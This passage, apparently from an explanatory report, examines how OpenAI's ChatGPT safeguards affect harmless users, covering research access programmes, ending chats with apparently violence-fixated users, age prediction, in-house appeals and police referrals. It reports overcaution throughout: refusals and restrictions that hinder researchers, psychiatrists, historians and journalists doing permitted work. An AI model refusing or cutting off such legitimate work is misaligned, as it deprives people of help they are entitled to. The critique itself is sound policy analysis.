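Far more harmless users have a request refused than are contacted by the police. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. The programme gives vetted users a less restricted service, but only at select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for people who defend computer systems. Vetting helps a large university more than a small clinic or a scientist working alone, even if their requests are equally harmless.

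Restrictions on violent subjects affect other professions. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. A psychiatrist who writes up a patient's violent fantasies every week could seem fixated too. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, which may hinder historians and journalists. Teenagers will lose access to practical information about weapons, and so will any adult whom OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes for a teenager.

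People can appeal against OpenAI's enforcement decisions, and the company reviews those appeals itself. Its April account of the process gave no deadline or success rate and named no outside body that users could turn to next. A correct decision that arrives after a month may be of little use to a clinician in the middle of a week's work.

Users also can't appeal unless they know that something has happened. A banned user knows, but other users may never find out that a reviewer has read their chat or that a false alarm has extended its storage by two years. A person referred to the police may learn of it only when officers arrive, and restoring their ChatGPT account would not undo the visit.

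OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats it ends automatically or the error rate of its age prediction. Counts of successful appeals would also help, but they would understate the mistakes, since many people who lose an account unfairly will open one with a competitor instead of appealing.
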